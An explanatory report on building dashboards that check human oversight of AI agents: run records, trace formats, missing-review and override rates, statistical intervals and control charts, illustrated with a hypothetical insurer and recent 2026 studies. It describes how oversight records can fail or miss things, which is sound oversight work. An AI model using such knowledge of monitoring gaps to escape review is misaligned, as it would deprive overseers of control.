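# Monitoring dashboards for AI use in organisations: overrides, missing reviewers and unapproved workflows

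## AI run records and the controls they are meant to check

Organisations increasingly give office work to AI agents, which are programs built on a language model that can search files, operate other software and carry out a task in several steps. The software that runs an agent can automatically log each piece of work in a run record, which lists who started the work, which model and tools the agent used, what it did, who approved the result and what happened to the result afterwards. An organisation can compute a few numbers from many run records and show them on a dashboard. Some of these numbers describe the AI, while others describe the organisation's rules for using it, such as requiring a second person to approve a large payment. Numbers about the rules can show that staff skip a rule or that the checks it requires never find a problem.

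### One insurance claim, from request to payment

In a hypothetical case, a driver asks a motor insurer for €2,400 to repair a door. Maria, a claims handler, has an AI agent draft the decision. The insurer requires a second handler to check any draft decision to pay more than €1,000.

| What happens | What the software records |
|---|---|
| Maria opens the claim and asks for a draft | Her login, the claim number, the text of her request, the start time |
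| The software passes the request to a language model | The model it asked for, the model that answered, the version of the agent software |
| The agent opens the policy, the photographs and the garage's quote | Each tool call, with its inputs, its result and the time |
| The agent needs an outside database of past claims, and the software asks Maria for permission | The wording of the permission prompt, the answer, and whether a person or a stored setting gave it |
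| The agent proposes to pay €1,900 | The draft and the files behind it |
| A second handler checks the draft | The reviewer's login, the times of opening and closing, the decision, any changes |
| The insurer pays and writes to the driver | The final amount, the time, and later any complaint or correction |

Kainan and Hershman (2026), who work at the software company JFrog, set out a detailed design for such a record in *Agentic process evidence*. They mainly consider code-writing agents, though they count a customer support case as the same sort of process. Their design logs every session with the agent, then adds a signed statement that links the sessions to whatever they produced. It has separate fields for the model requested and the model actually used, so an insurer that had approved one version could see when a different one had been used.

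The design also allows a record to be complete without naming a separate reviewer. The field for an accountable owner is compulsory but the field for reviewers is optional, and in the worked example the same email address fills both. A signature does not solve this problem. Kainan and Hershman explain that it shows nobody has altered the statement since signing, but not that the contents are true or include everything relevant, and that it does not stop anyone deleting the file. They describe the components but do not report them in operation.

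Logs in ordinary use tend to record less. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that current logging concentrates on inputs, outputs, times, tool calls, model versions and errors, and leaves out where a human checked something and who owned the final decision. In Maria's case, such a log would keep the first rows of the table but omit the reviewer's row. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) documents a milder version of this gap at a real company. Its developers installed Langfuse, an open-source logging tool, and could then trace each call to the language model, but the logs linked use to the customer organisation, not the individual. An insurer buying from such a supplier would see its own name in the logs instead of Maria's. Recording individual users would have required changes to the login and logging systems, and might have reduced data privacy.

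### What counts as a control

A control is a rule or step meant to prevent or catch harm. Maria's insurer has at least two controls, a second check on drafts above €1,000 and a permission prompt before the agent goes to an outside database. The prompt is also a safeguard, which is a control built into the software, and it can block the agent until somebody answers.

Each control can fail in its own way. If the second handler changes the AI's figure from €1,900 to €2,400, that is an override, and the control may be working as the insurer hoped. If Maria ticks "always allow" so that the prompt never appears again, that is a bypass. A payment of €1,900 has a missing reviewer if no reviewer is on record, or if the reviewer is Maria herself or someone without the training to judge a repair quote. A nominal review is harder to spot, because the second handler is on record as the reviewer but never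 looked at the photographs. One way to detect this is a planted test, in which the insurer slips a claim with a known error into the reviewer's queue.

An unapproved workflow is a use of AI that is not in the organisation's registry, the list of AI systems and uses it has approved. For example, an employee at an insurer might paste a claim into a private chatbot that is not in the registry. This probably leaves no run record, so every number on the dashboard depends on coverage, the share of actual AI use that the records capture.

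A dashboard built on these records can describe the model's performance, such as the share of drafts with the right amount. It can also describe the staff, such as how many claims Maria clears in an hour, which raises questions about the employer's duties towards the people it monitors. The third use, and the only one discussed here, is to show whether a control works, such as how many drafts above €1,000 had a qualified second reader and how many of the wrong ones that reader caught. An indicator is a number computed from records to show whether a control works. A governance signal is an indicator value that suggests a weak point in the organisation's own arrangements rather than a fault in the model. The software can raise a notice, or flag, when an indicator crosses a set threshold.

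A model can perform well even when the control on it isn't working. Suppose 98 of every 100 drafts are right. If the second handlers all stopped reading them, the insurer would make few extra bad payments, and a chart of accuracy would hardly change.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into three layers. In the real-time layer, somebody corrects a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist fixes an AI-written report on one patient. In the systemic layer, people study results over days or weeks and then change the AI system, the task, the staffing or the organisation. In the compliance layer, officers enforce laws and contracts. Maria's colleague works in the real-time layer. The governance dashboard is for people in the other two layers, who need to know whether the colleague's check works.

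### Leading and lagging indicators

The terms for measuring controls come largely from industries where a failed control can kill people. A lagging indicator counts harm or failure after the event, such as the insurer's wrong payments that passed the second check and were found in an audit. A leading indicator measures whether the control is working before anything goes wrong, such as the share of this week's drafts above €1,000 that a second handler opened.

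*Developing process safety indicators* (2006), a guide by Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) for chemical plants and other major hazard sites, assumes that a company already has a safety management system. It deals with whether the risk controls in that system are, in HSE's words, "effective and operating as intended". The same assumption applies to AI. If the insurer has never written down who must check what, no dashboard can show whether the checking happens.

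IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, argues that a plant cannot infer from its lost-time injury rate, the usual count of workplace accidents, whether a process safety problem is developing. Slips and falls have little to do with the state of a pressure valve. Controls on AI need separate indicators for the same reason, since the accuracy of Maria's agent has little to do with whether the second check is working. IChemE also warns that neither lagging metrics, which describe past events, nor leading metrics, which give people a chance to act early, can predict the next loss of control.

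The same limit applies to AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) discusses a proposal that AI laboratories track how many defects get through their checks and how long each takes to surface. These are lagging indicators, as their proposers acknowledge, and by the time they change, the flawed work is already in use.

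### What practitioners told NIST

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of AI monitoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published it in March as NIST AI 800-4. The researchers started with 23 papers and followed citations and suggestions until they had 87. Between April and May 2025 they also held three online workshops, one with 33 federal staff, one with 26 outside experts and one with 157 members of a NIST consortium. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. Nobody recorded the sessions, so the quotations come from notes.

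The result is six categories of monitoring:

- Functionality: does the system still work as intended?
- Operational: does the service stay up across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: how do people and the system interact, and is the system transparent to them?
- Security: where is it open to attack and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to laws, standards, controls and guidelines?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

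Whether the second handler's check catches bad drafts falls somewhere between compliance and human factors, and none of the six monitoring categories quite covers it. Compliance monitoring comes closest, and its definition includes the word "controls", but it concerns whether the AI system adheres to them.

The findings on those two categories, and on the state of the logs, are also the most relevant to run records. Under operational monitoring, practitioners reported trouble collecting logs from systems spread over many machines and services. For Maria's claim, the agent's log may be held by a supplier, the review in the claims software and the payment in the accounts system. Without a shared claim number, nobody can link these records. Participants listed more problems under human factors than under any other category. They thought that organisations make too little use of the usage data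 they already collect and understand too little about how people behave around AI. Asking users directly is not an easy substitute, because people ignore pop-up surveys or answer only when they are unhappy. Human factors also made up a larger share of the workshop comments than of the published literature, which Rao and colleagues think may mean that researchers have neglected the subject.

The survey has little on compliance. Participants said that many organisations do not monitor for breaches of their terms of service, and that the rules are hard to keep up with. Deciding what to monitor seemed harder than working out how to monitor it. One participant asked how anyone can trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures". The survey is evidence of what practitioners find hard, but it does not measure how many organisations have broken logs or idle reviewers,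 and the papers reviewed go no later than June 2025.

### What the law asks for

The European Union's AI Act requires logs and human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. These are AI systems used in sensitive fields listed in its Annex III, such as employment and education, and AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in its Annex I. Maria's agent may well fall into neither group. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out that a system can operate in an Annex III field and still not count as high-risk, so the insurer would have to check.

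If the agent is high-risk, three articles of the EU AI Act matter. One of them, *Article 12* (on the European Commission's website), requires the system to be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and must support monitoring by both the provider, who supplies the system, and the deployer, who uses it. The article sets minimum contents for logs only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces against a database, where the log must identify the people who verified the result. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), a tool for automated checks against the Act, treats an operator's ID as a mandatory field in every log, which is sensible practice but stricter than the wording of Article 12. An insurer could satisfy that wording and still have no way to count missing reviewers.

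Article 14 covers oversight. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output), disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Bodkin and colleagues note that the article is vague about how well they must understand the system. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues that Article 14 therefore sets a harder test for records than Article 12 does, because a log can meet the letter of the logging duty and still be useless as evidence that anyone could have overseen a given decision.

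The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties, which include assigning oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it, monitoring the system in use, and keeping the automatic logs under the deployer's control for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions that follow EU rules on internal governance count as meeting the monitoring duty. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, says companies tend to produce an organisational chart as proof of oversight. It wants to see a named reviewer, that person's authority, the trigger for stepping in, an escalation route and a record of what happened. A run record could hold most of this information.

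None of these duties applies yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The amendment did not change the wording of the three articles. It also keeps the exemption for systems already on the market before the new dates, unless their design changes significantly. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. For agents, the exemption will depend largely on whether replacing the underlying model counts as a significant change.

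US bank supervisors, by contrast, exclude generative and agentic AI from their guidance on model risk, the danger of losses from relying on a faulty or misused quantitative model. Three federal agencies reissued this long-standing guidance on 17 April 2026. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* calls generative and agentic AI "novel and rapidly evolving" and says that a bank's own risk management should determine the controls for any tool the guidance leaves out. The guidance still covers traditional statistical models and other AI, but it sets no enforceable standards for them, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), one of the three agencies, announced plans for a public request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative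 and agentic systems.

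## How an indicator is built from run records

The motor insurer wants to use its run records to measure the share of required second checks that nobody did. To do this, it has to collect the records in one format, join them to the systems that hold the rules and the reviews, test each run against the rule, count the results and decide which values need attention. An error at any step can easily be bigger than the problem the insurer is looking for.

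Suppose the claims agent completes 10,000 runs in a month. Most of them produce letters, policy look-ups or small payments. In 1,200 runs the agent drafts a decision to pay more than €1,000, so a second handler has to check the draft. The database has no record of a review for 72 of those drafts.

### Collecting traces in a common format

Most software for running agents can export a trace, a record of one run made up of nested entries called spans. Each span covers one operation, such as a call to the language model or a search in the policy database, and contains a start time, an end time and some named fields. The trace for Maria's claim would have one long span for the whole run, with a shorter span inside it for each model call and tool call.

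OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that maintains a common format for traces and a protocol for sending them between systems. The format doesn't specify field names, so the project also publishes semantic conventions, which are lists of agreed names and meanings, including a set for generative AI. In April 2026, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* required every agent span to name the operation and the provider. The agent's ID, the conversation ID and the model requested were required only if available. The model that produced the answer was only a recommended field, so the insurer has to check that its software records it. Prompts and answers are left out of the trace unless somebody turns on their recording, because they are likely to contain personal data.

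The conventions are still unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, that they have the status "Development", and that they had no official release by 21 August. According to Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field `gen_ai.system` with `gen_ai.provider.name`. Software that already used version 1.36 or earlier is supposed to keep sending the old names until its user opts in to the new ones, so two products that both follow the conventions can use different names for the same field. Anhaia, in *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026*, gives the example of a dashboard that filters on `gen_ai.request.model` and so misses every span from a library that calls the same field `llm.model_name`. At the insurer, such a mismatch would drop some of the 10,000 runs from the count without any error message.

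The usual place to fix this is a collector, a program that sits between the agents and the database. In Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026), the collector converts the different naming schemes into one and redacts sensitive content before passing the traces on. Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, warns that token counts (tokens are the chunks of text by which suppliers charge) do not always mean the same thing and also need normalising before they reach a cost dashboard. Under the conventions, the input count should include tokens served from a cache. A library that leaves those out would report lower use for the same work, which matters if one of the insurer's controls is a spending limit.

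Some suppliers now do part of the data collection. Smith (2026), in *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, reports that Anthropic added OpenTelemetry export to its developer platform in October, as a public beta. For a framework without such an export, somebody has to write the code that produces the spans. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says this takes substantial engineering time for each new framework, and describes a trial in which AI agents plan and write the code and engineers review it. An insurer can also send all model calls through a gateway, a single checkpoint that logs them. As Wang points out, the gateway misses any call that bypasses it, as well as tools that run on the agent's own machine.

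OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, the project's list of fields as it stood before the move, covers models, agents, tools, conversations, workflows and evaluation scores. The larger gap for a governance indicator is that it has no field for a reviewer, an approval or a registry entry. A standard trace of Maria's claim would therefore stop at the draft, and the insurer would have to identify the second handler from another source.

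### Joining the trace to the rule and the review

Five sources hold what the insurer needs to know about a single draft.

| Source | What it adds | What links it to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Trace | Agent, models, tool calls, times | Run ID |
| Claims software | Amount of the draft, date of payment | Draft number |
| Registry | Approved use, required control, owner of the control | Agent ID |
| Staff directory | Team, role and training of handler and reviewer | Login |
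| Review system | Reviewer, times of opening and closing, decision | Draft number |

Errors tend to occur in the links between records. The draft number is not a standard trace field, so the insurer's developers have to add it. Every system already has the claim number, but it is not a reliable substitute because the agent may draft the same claim three times. If a colleague checked the first draft and Maria paid the third, a join on the claim number would show a review even though nobody had reviewed the paid draft.

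The login has to identify one person or one agent. Daya, Dunlap and colleagues (2026) describe in *Operationalizing Governed Agentic Workflows in Regulated Finance* how their company Zafin, which makes software for banks, does this. Its agents have identities in the same corporate directory as the staff, no agent may use a shared or anonymous account, and every agent run passes through an OpenTelemetry proxy that logs the model, the token counts and the delay. The system also records the time of each human approval. These records would be good material for an indicator, but the study doesn't compute one. It covers 49 software changes and estimates effort savings of 38% on one product and 76% on another. These estimates don't show whether the approvals caught any faults.

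### Applying the rule and counting

A written rule is rarely precise enough for a computer to apply. "A second handler checks any draft above €1,000" leaves open when the check has to happen and who may do it. For each payment above €1,000 that the agent drafted, the insurer might search the run records for a review of that same draft that a different, qualified employee finished before the money went out. The test applies at the moment of payment because a test on the day of the draft would count every review still in the queue as missing. A payment can fail this test in several ways, including having a reviewer who is not independent, but in the example all 72 failures are drafts with no reviewer on record.

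Each run then gets one of four results: no review required, review done, review missing or unable to judge. The insurer needs the fourth for cases such as a trace that arrives without an amount. If the software treats the blank as zero, it counts the run as needing no review and leaves it out of the indicator. *AI Trust OS* (Bandara, Gunaratna and colleagues, 2026) includes a category like the fourth in its design for an automated compliance system, where the result of a check can be pass, fail or untested.

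The insurer can now calculate the rate of missing reviews, which depends heavily on the denominator. The 72 missing reviews are 6% of the 1,200 that were due, but only 0.72% of all 10,000 runs. Only the 6% describes how often the control fails when it is needed. The lower figure also depends on how much unrelated work the agent does. If the agent wrote 10,000 more letters next month and the handlers again skipped 72 of 1,200 reviews, the rate per run would fall to 0.36%. The dashboard would then show an improvement even though the handlers were skipping the same share of reviews.

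### Why an absent record is not an absent review

Before asking the handlers for an explanation, the insurer looks up all 72 drafts in the claims software, which keeps its own history. For 40 of them, the history shows that a second handler logged in and made a decision before the payment. Those reviews never reached the dashboard's database because an export job had failed. For the other 32, the insurer finds no record of a review in any system, and the handlers confirm that nobody checked. The true figure is 32 of 1,200, or 2.7%.

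So more than half of the apparent failures were logging faults. The handlers did 1,168 reviews, and the system lost 40 of the entries (3.4%). If they had done all 1,200, the same loss rate would still have produced about 41 "missing" reviews. An indicator of a rare failure only works if the system loses records much less often than handlers miss reviews.

Records can disappear even when nothing has broken. *Traccia* (Naik, Saroj and colleagues, 2026) describes a governance platform of the same name, built on OpenTelemetry, and several of its ordinary settings can cause this. The platform applies a default sampling rate, so it may keep only some of the traces. It limits nesting to ten levels of spans, to stop a faulty loop from using up the memory, so an approval step buried deeper than that could leave no span. It also deletes raw traces after a period set by the customer's billing plan,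 but keeps its records of human review in a separate database. A year later, an insurer whose plan has a short retention period might still have its reviews but no longer have the traces of the runs they belonged to.

Sampling is a particular problem for controls that depend on a run's outcome. The OpenTelemetry conventions list the fields, including the operation, provider and model, that software should supply at the start of a span because they may affect the decision to keep it. Nobody knows at that point whether the draft will exceed €1,000. An insurer that keeps one run in ten, chosen at the start, would expect to retain about 120 of the 1,200 drafts and three of the 32 missing reviews. If it samples runs and reviews separately, most of the runs it keeps will have no matching review, making the indicator useless. It is safer to keep every trace, or to decide which to keep after the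 run has ended.

A system can also make gaps in its records easier to interpret by showing whether it was running. In Zafin's software, each agent session sends a regular signal, called a heartbeat, and the system flags the session as stuck when the signal stops. The insurer could add a heartbeat to its review system. An hour with no reviews but a working heartbeat would then mean a quiet hour, while an hour with neither would probably mean a broken export. Bandara and colleagues' software records every scan, including those that find nothing, so an auditor can tell a clean result from a scan that never ran.

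The correction from 72 to 32 has its own bias, because the insurer investigated only the drafts that looked bad, and that can only lower the rate. Some of the 1,128 drafts that looked fine may have looked that way only because the software attached another draft's review to them, so the insurer should also check a random sample of those.

Lost runs are harder to notice than lost reviews, because a run that left no record is missing from both the numerator and the denominator. The insurer therefore needs a separate count of the runs that should have happened. Suppose every claim above €1,000 is meant to go through the agent, and the accounts show 1,260 such payments in the month, 60 more than the 1,200 in the run records. If a second handler checked all 60, the missing share is 32 of 1,260, or 2.5%. If nobody checked any of them, it is 92 of 1,260, or 7.3%. Until somebody looks into those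 60 payments, the insurer can only report that the share is between 2.5% and 7.3%.

### What small numbers can show

Suppose the accounts do agree and 32 of 1,200 is right. That is an exact count for one month, but the insurer would like to know how often its handlers tend to skip a check, and a single month can look better or worse than that by luck. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, gives a range of underlying rates that are reasonably compatible with the count. For *x* missing reviews out of *n*, with *p* = *x*/*n*, and *z* = 1.96 for the customary 95% interval, its two ends are

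$$\frac{p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{p(1-p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

For 32 of 1,200, this gives an interval of 1.9% to 3.7%. The insurer's small team for classic cars had 20 drafts above €1,000 and missed two of the checks. Its rate is 10%, which looks almost four times as bad as the company's on a chart of teams, but its interval runs from 2.8% to 30.1%. The team may be much worse than the company as a whole or about average, so the two rates cannot safely be ranked.

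A team that skips checks at the company's rate of 2.7% would skip two or more out of 20 in about one month in ten. If the insurer has ten teams of this size, it should expect roughly one of them to look this bad each month even when nothing is wrong. For this reason alone, a dashboard that sorts teams by their raw rate will tend to put small teams at the top and bottom.

The simpler formula in many textbooks, *p* plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly here. For two missing reviews out of 20, it gives a range from minus 3% to 23%, but a share of reviews can't be negative. For none out of 20, it gives 0% at both ends, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. The Wilson interval for none out of 20 is 0% to 16.1%, so a team with no missing reviews in a month could still have an underlying rate of nearly one in six.

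The Wilson interval is calculated as if reviews were independent and the records were correct. In practice, omissions come in clusters, for instance when the only qualified reviewer is ill for a week, so the true uncertainty is greater than the formula suggests. Logging errors can also put the correct figure outside the interval. Before the insurer found the lost entries, it would have computed an interval of 4.8% to 7.5% from its 72 missing reviews, but the correct figure was 2.7%. When logging is poor, a narrow interval is misleading, and more data narrows it further without correcting the error.

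### Splitting by risk level

An average over all 1,200 reviews gives a €1,100 scratch the same weight as a €40,000 write-off. Suppose that 100 of the drafts were for more than €10,000, and that ten of the 32 missing reviews were among them. The insurer would then find that 10% of reviews were missing for drafts above €10,000, compared with 2% for the rest.

| Draft amount | Reviews due | Missing | Rate | Wilson interval |
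|---|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 to €10,000 | 1,100 | 22 | 2.0% | 1.3% to 3.0% |
| Above €10,000 | 100 | 10 | 10.0% | 5.5% to 17.4% |
| All | 1,200 | 32 | 2.7% | 1.9% to 3.7% |

The intervals do not overlap here, even though the second group is small, so the insurer has good reason to think that its handlers skip the check more often on the largest payments. The overall figure of 2.7% does not show this difference. It can also change when the handlers' behaviour does not. If the number of large drafts rose from 100 to 200 next month within the same total of 1,200, and the skip rate in each group stayed the same, the overall rate would rise to 3.3%.

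Someone has to assign each run a risk level, preferably before seeing the results. The insurer can use the amount of the payment, which is crude but hard to dispute. Other work has no comparable number. *Toward AI epidemiology* (Tempest-Walters, 2026) proposes reducing every exchange between an expert and an AI to eight standard fields, one of which is a risk level of high, medium or low. A second language model would assign the level on a scale fixed in advance, based on how much harm would follow if someone acted on the AI's conclusion and it was wrong. The proposal is at an early stage. In a small trial, the judging model gave the same scores for agreement with policy and with evidence when it ran twice, which suggests that the scores are consistent but does not show that they are accurate.

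Each split also makes the groups smaller. Splitting ten teams by three risk levels gives 30 groups, and many would be as hard to interpret as the two missing reviews out of 20. The insurer is better off choosing one or two splits whose results would change what it does.

### Control charts, thresholds and the flag

Many organisations would simply choose a round number as the threshold for a flag. A control chart, which Walter Shewhart devised for factory production in the 1920s, uses the past record instead. It plots the rate for each period around the long-run average *p̄*, with limits at

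$$\bar p \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}{n}}$$

If the insurer's long-run average is 2.7% and it has 1,200 reviews due each month, the limits are 1.3% and 4.1%. A month with 40 missing reviews (3.3%) is worse than the month with 32, but it is inside the limits, and a manager who looks for the cause of the rise will probably waste a week. Months with 55 (4.6%) or ten (0.8%) are outside the limits and need an explanation. In the month with ten, the handlers may have improved, or somebody may have changed a field name and broken the test.

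For the classic-car team the upper limit is 13.5%, so three missing out of 20 raises a flag but two does not. The lower limit would be below zero, so the chart could never show that the team had improved. The formula is also a rough approximation at this size. Three or more missing would happen by chance in about 1.5% of months, over ten times as often as the limits are meant to allow. Combining three or four months of data into each point for such a team would help with both problems.

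A control chart detects change, so it can miss a process that is consistently bad. If handlers had skipped 30% of checks every month for three years, every point would lie within the limits. The insurer therefore also needs a threshold based on its own rules, such as no more than 1% of reviews missing, and none missing above €10,000. This month clearly exceeds the 1% limit, since the whole interval from 1.9% to 3.7% lies above it, but it would not raise a flag on the control chart. Staff who know a threshold may learn to stay just under it.

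The flag has to go to a person, so the registry should name an owner for each control. Such lists go out of date, so it is worth checking automatically against the staff directory that the owner still works at the company. A useful flag includes the percentage with its count and denominator, the list of drafts behind it, and a note of whether anyone has ruled out lost records. In the design by Bandara and colleagues, a failed check creates an action item with an owner, a severity, a suggested remedy and a description of the check that would confirm the repair. The software reruns that check when somebody closes the item.

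### Traccia

Traccia is one of two published designs intended to cover most of this chain in a single product. Naik and colleagues, most of whom work at the company Algen.AI, describe a system in seven layers. A code library intercepts the agent's calls to models and tools and records them as OpenTelemetry spans. The server rebuilds each run from its spans, puts model names and token counts into a common form, and compares the results with thresholds the customer sets. The layers above that contain a registry of AI systems with a risk level for each, a queue in which compliance officers approve or reject flagged traces, and a log of incidents. Finally, the platform exports an evidence file that links each record to an article of the EU AI Act and includes a cryptographic hash to reveal tampering.

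The thresholds in the paper cover spending, retries, duration, token use and errors, but not missing reviews. The review queue records who decided and what they decided, but it is for compliance officers looking at flagged runs. The insurer's rule requires a colleague to look at every draft above €1,000 before payment. To count the drafts that missed this review, the insurer would have to build its own indicator, though Traccia would supply some of the parts.

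The closest thing to a governance indicator is a check for missing safeguards. When a run ends, the software uses the spans to determine whether the agent called a model or used tools, then lists the expected safeguards it did not find. It recognises a safeguard only if the developer labelled it, the model's provider sent a signal such as "content filter", or a tool's error message contained certain keywords. A working safeguard that has no label and sends no signal will look the same as a missing one. As with the 40 lost reviews, the remedy is to check the system itself before concluding that something is missing.

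As evidence, the paper describes what the platform would record at each stage of one illustrative case, an assistant that recommends whether to approve a loan. It also compares Traccia's features with those of eight other platforms. The loan example shows that the parts fit together, but Naik and colleagues do not report how often the safeguard check is right, how many records the platform loses in normal use, or whether any organisation found and fixed a weak control because of the platform.

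### AI Trust OS

AI Trust OS uses records that an organisation already has. It connects to tools such as LangSmith and Datadog, which developers use to debug their AI systems, and reads each trace's metadata but not the prompts. It checks whether tracing is on, whether the logs hide personal data and whether anyone has set up quality tests. It also checks whether the system that produced each trace is in the registry. If not, it adds the system as "pending review" and assigns an administrator to register it properly. Other checks cover the settings of cloud storage, login systems and code repositories. Each result counts towards every legal or industry standard it seems relevant to, so one check can serve several audits.

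Bandara and colleagues tested the system once, on 6 April 2026, on a workspace named Acme Financial Services with eight connected products. It found one model in use that was missing from the registry, and publicly accessible storage. It scored the company 61 out of 100 for compliance and predicted a score of 84 if the company repaired the worst faults within a week. Bandara and colleagues treat this prediction as validating the system's forecasts, although nobody had yet made the repairs. Finding a real gap in the registry counts in the design's favour. But the test had no independent list of the AI systems in use, so it can't show how many unregistered models the system missed, and there is no error rate for any of the checks. Bandara and colleagues acknowledge that using a single workspace limits their conclusions, and want to follow several organisations over time.

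The published counts are inconsistent. The text mentions six check results, while the table lists eight. The table gives a total of four critical findings, but its rows add up to five. The critical finding missing from the text concerns the code repository.

A more serious problem is how the system links its checks to the rules. It reports a failure under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which covers human oversight, because its scan of LangSmith traces found names, email addresses and tax numbers in the logs, and a model reference without a fixed version. Those are real faults, but they are unrelated to whether a person could understand, correct or stop the AI. If the company cleaned up its logs, its result for human oversight could change from fail to pass without any change in what its reviewers do.

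## Overrides of the AI's output

An override happens when a person rejects, changes or stops what the AI produced or was doing. At Maria's insurer, the dashboard can show the percentage of overrides among the 1,168 drafts that a second handler reviewed last month. This rate is easy to compute, but it can't show on its own whether the handlers are paying attention, because a low rate could mean either that the AI is excellent or that the team approves everything.

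### Rejections, corrections and interruptions

A rejection discards the whole output, as when the second handler decides the claim from scratch. A correction changes part of the output, for example by raising the payment from €1,900 to €2,400. An interruption stops the agent before it has finished, for example when Maria notices that it has opened the policy of another driver with the same name.

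The insurer should count interrupted runs and rejected drafts separately. An interrupted run may never produce a draft, so the insurer should measure interruptions per run or per turn (the work between a user's instruction and the agent's next stop), not per draft. The counts also affect each other. If Maria gets better at stopping bad runs early, the second handler will see fewer bad drafts and reject fewer, even though they review as carefully as before.

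A handler's correction can be as minor as a comma or as important as an extra €500, so the record should include which field changed and by how much. The insurer could find many corrections by comparing each draft with the final payment, but the two may differ only because the garage sent a new invoice in the meantime.

Some overrides go unrecorded. In the eight-field record that Tempest-Walters proposes, the software registers an override only when the expert explicitly contests the recommendation through the interface. In the paper's example, an AI recommends refusing a mortgage because the applicant has been in work for only a short time. The expert contests this and adds context about the applicant's recovery from a bankruptcy, and the AI changes its recommendation to conditional approval. The record then holds both the override and the corrected recommendation. It would hold neither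 if the expert had closed the window and approved the mortgage in another system.

### Why the rate alone is ambiguous

Let *e* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *s* the chance that a reviewer overrides a wrong one, and *f* the chance that a reviewer overrides a right one. Then

$$\text{override rate} = e\,s + (1-e)\,f$$

The override rate is the sum of the errors that people caught, *e·s*, and the good outputs that they overrode, (1−*e*)·*f*. It leaves out the errors that they missed, *e*·(1−*s*).

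Two hypothetical insurers show how much this matters. Each has had people review 10,000 drafts.

| | Good AI, careful reviewers | Poor AI, careless reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of drafts that are wrong (*e*) | 5% | 30% |
| Chance of overriding a wrong draft (*s*) | 80% | 15% |
| Chance of overriding a right draft (*f*) | 1% | 0.7% |
| Wrong drafts overridden | 400 | 450 |
| Right drafts overridden | 95 | 49 |
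| All overrides | 495 (4.95%) | 499 (4.99%) |
| Wrong drafts that got through | 100 (1%) | 2,550 (25.5%) |

Both dashboards would show a 5% override rate, but the insurer with careless reviewers lets through 25 times as many errors as the other. Reading the overridden drafts wouldn't reveal the problem either. The careless reviewers' overrides were justified 90% of the time, compared with 81% at the other insurer, so an auditor who looked only at overrides would conclude that the careless reviewers had better judgement.

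Trends have the same weakness. If the override rate at the well-run insurer falls from 5% to 3%, the AI may have improved, with the share of wrong drafts falling from 5% to 2.6%. About 0.5% of all drafts would then contain undetected errors. Or the reviewers may have grown tired and now catch 41% of errors instead of 80%, in which case about 3% of all drafts would contain undetected errors.

The override rate becomes useful once the insurer has an independent estimate of *e*. Reviewers can't have caught more errors than they made overrides, so the share of drafts with uncaught errors is at least *e* minus the override rate. If an audit finds that 30% of drafts were wrong before review and reviewers overrode 5%, at least 25% of all drafts had errors that reviewers didn't catch. If the audit instead finds that 5% were wrong, the minimum is zero, and the insurer learns nothing about its reviewers.

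### Interruptions of a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) has data on how override behaviour changes with experience. It covers Claude Code, the company's agent for writing software. By default, the agent asks the user to approve each action. Users can instead bypass the permission prompt by having every action approved automatically, and they can interrupt the agent while it works.

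Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around ten sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users check each action beforehand and so rarely need to stop one, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. If so, someone who approves fewer actions individually and interrupts more may be supervising just as actively as before.

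Users don't always interrupt an AI agent because they have caught a mistake. Anthropic had its model Claude sort a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32% of them, the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction, which includes both the agent's mistakes and things the user had forgotten to mention. In another 17%, the agent was slow, had hung or was doing too much. Other users had received enough help (7%), wanted to take the next step themselves (7%) or had changed their minds about what they needed (5%).

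In the same study, however, the average number of interventions per session among Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This fall was probably good news, but only the success rate shows that. There is no such figure for the rise from 5% to 9%, which The Decoder, a technology news site, summed up by saying that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

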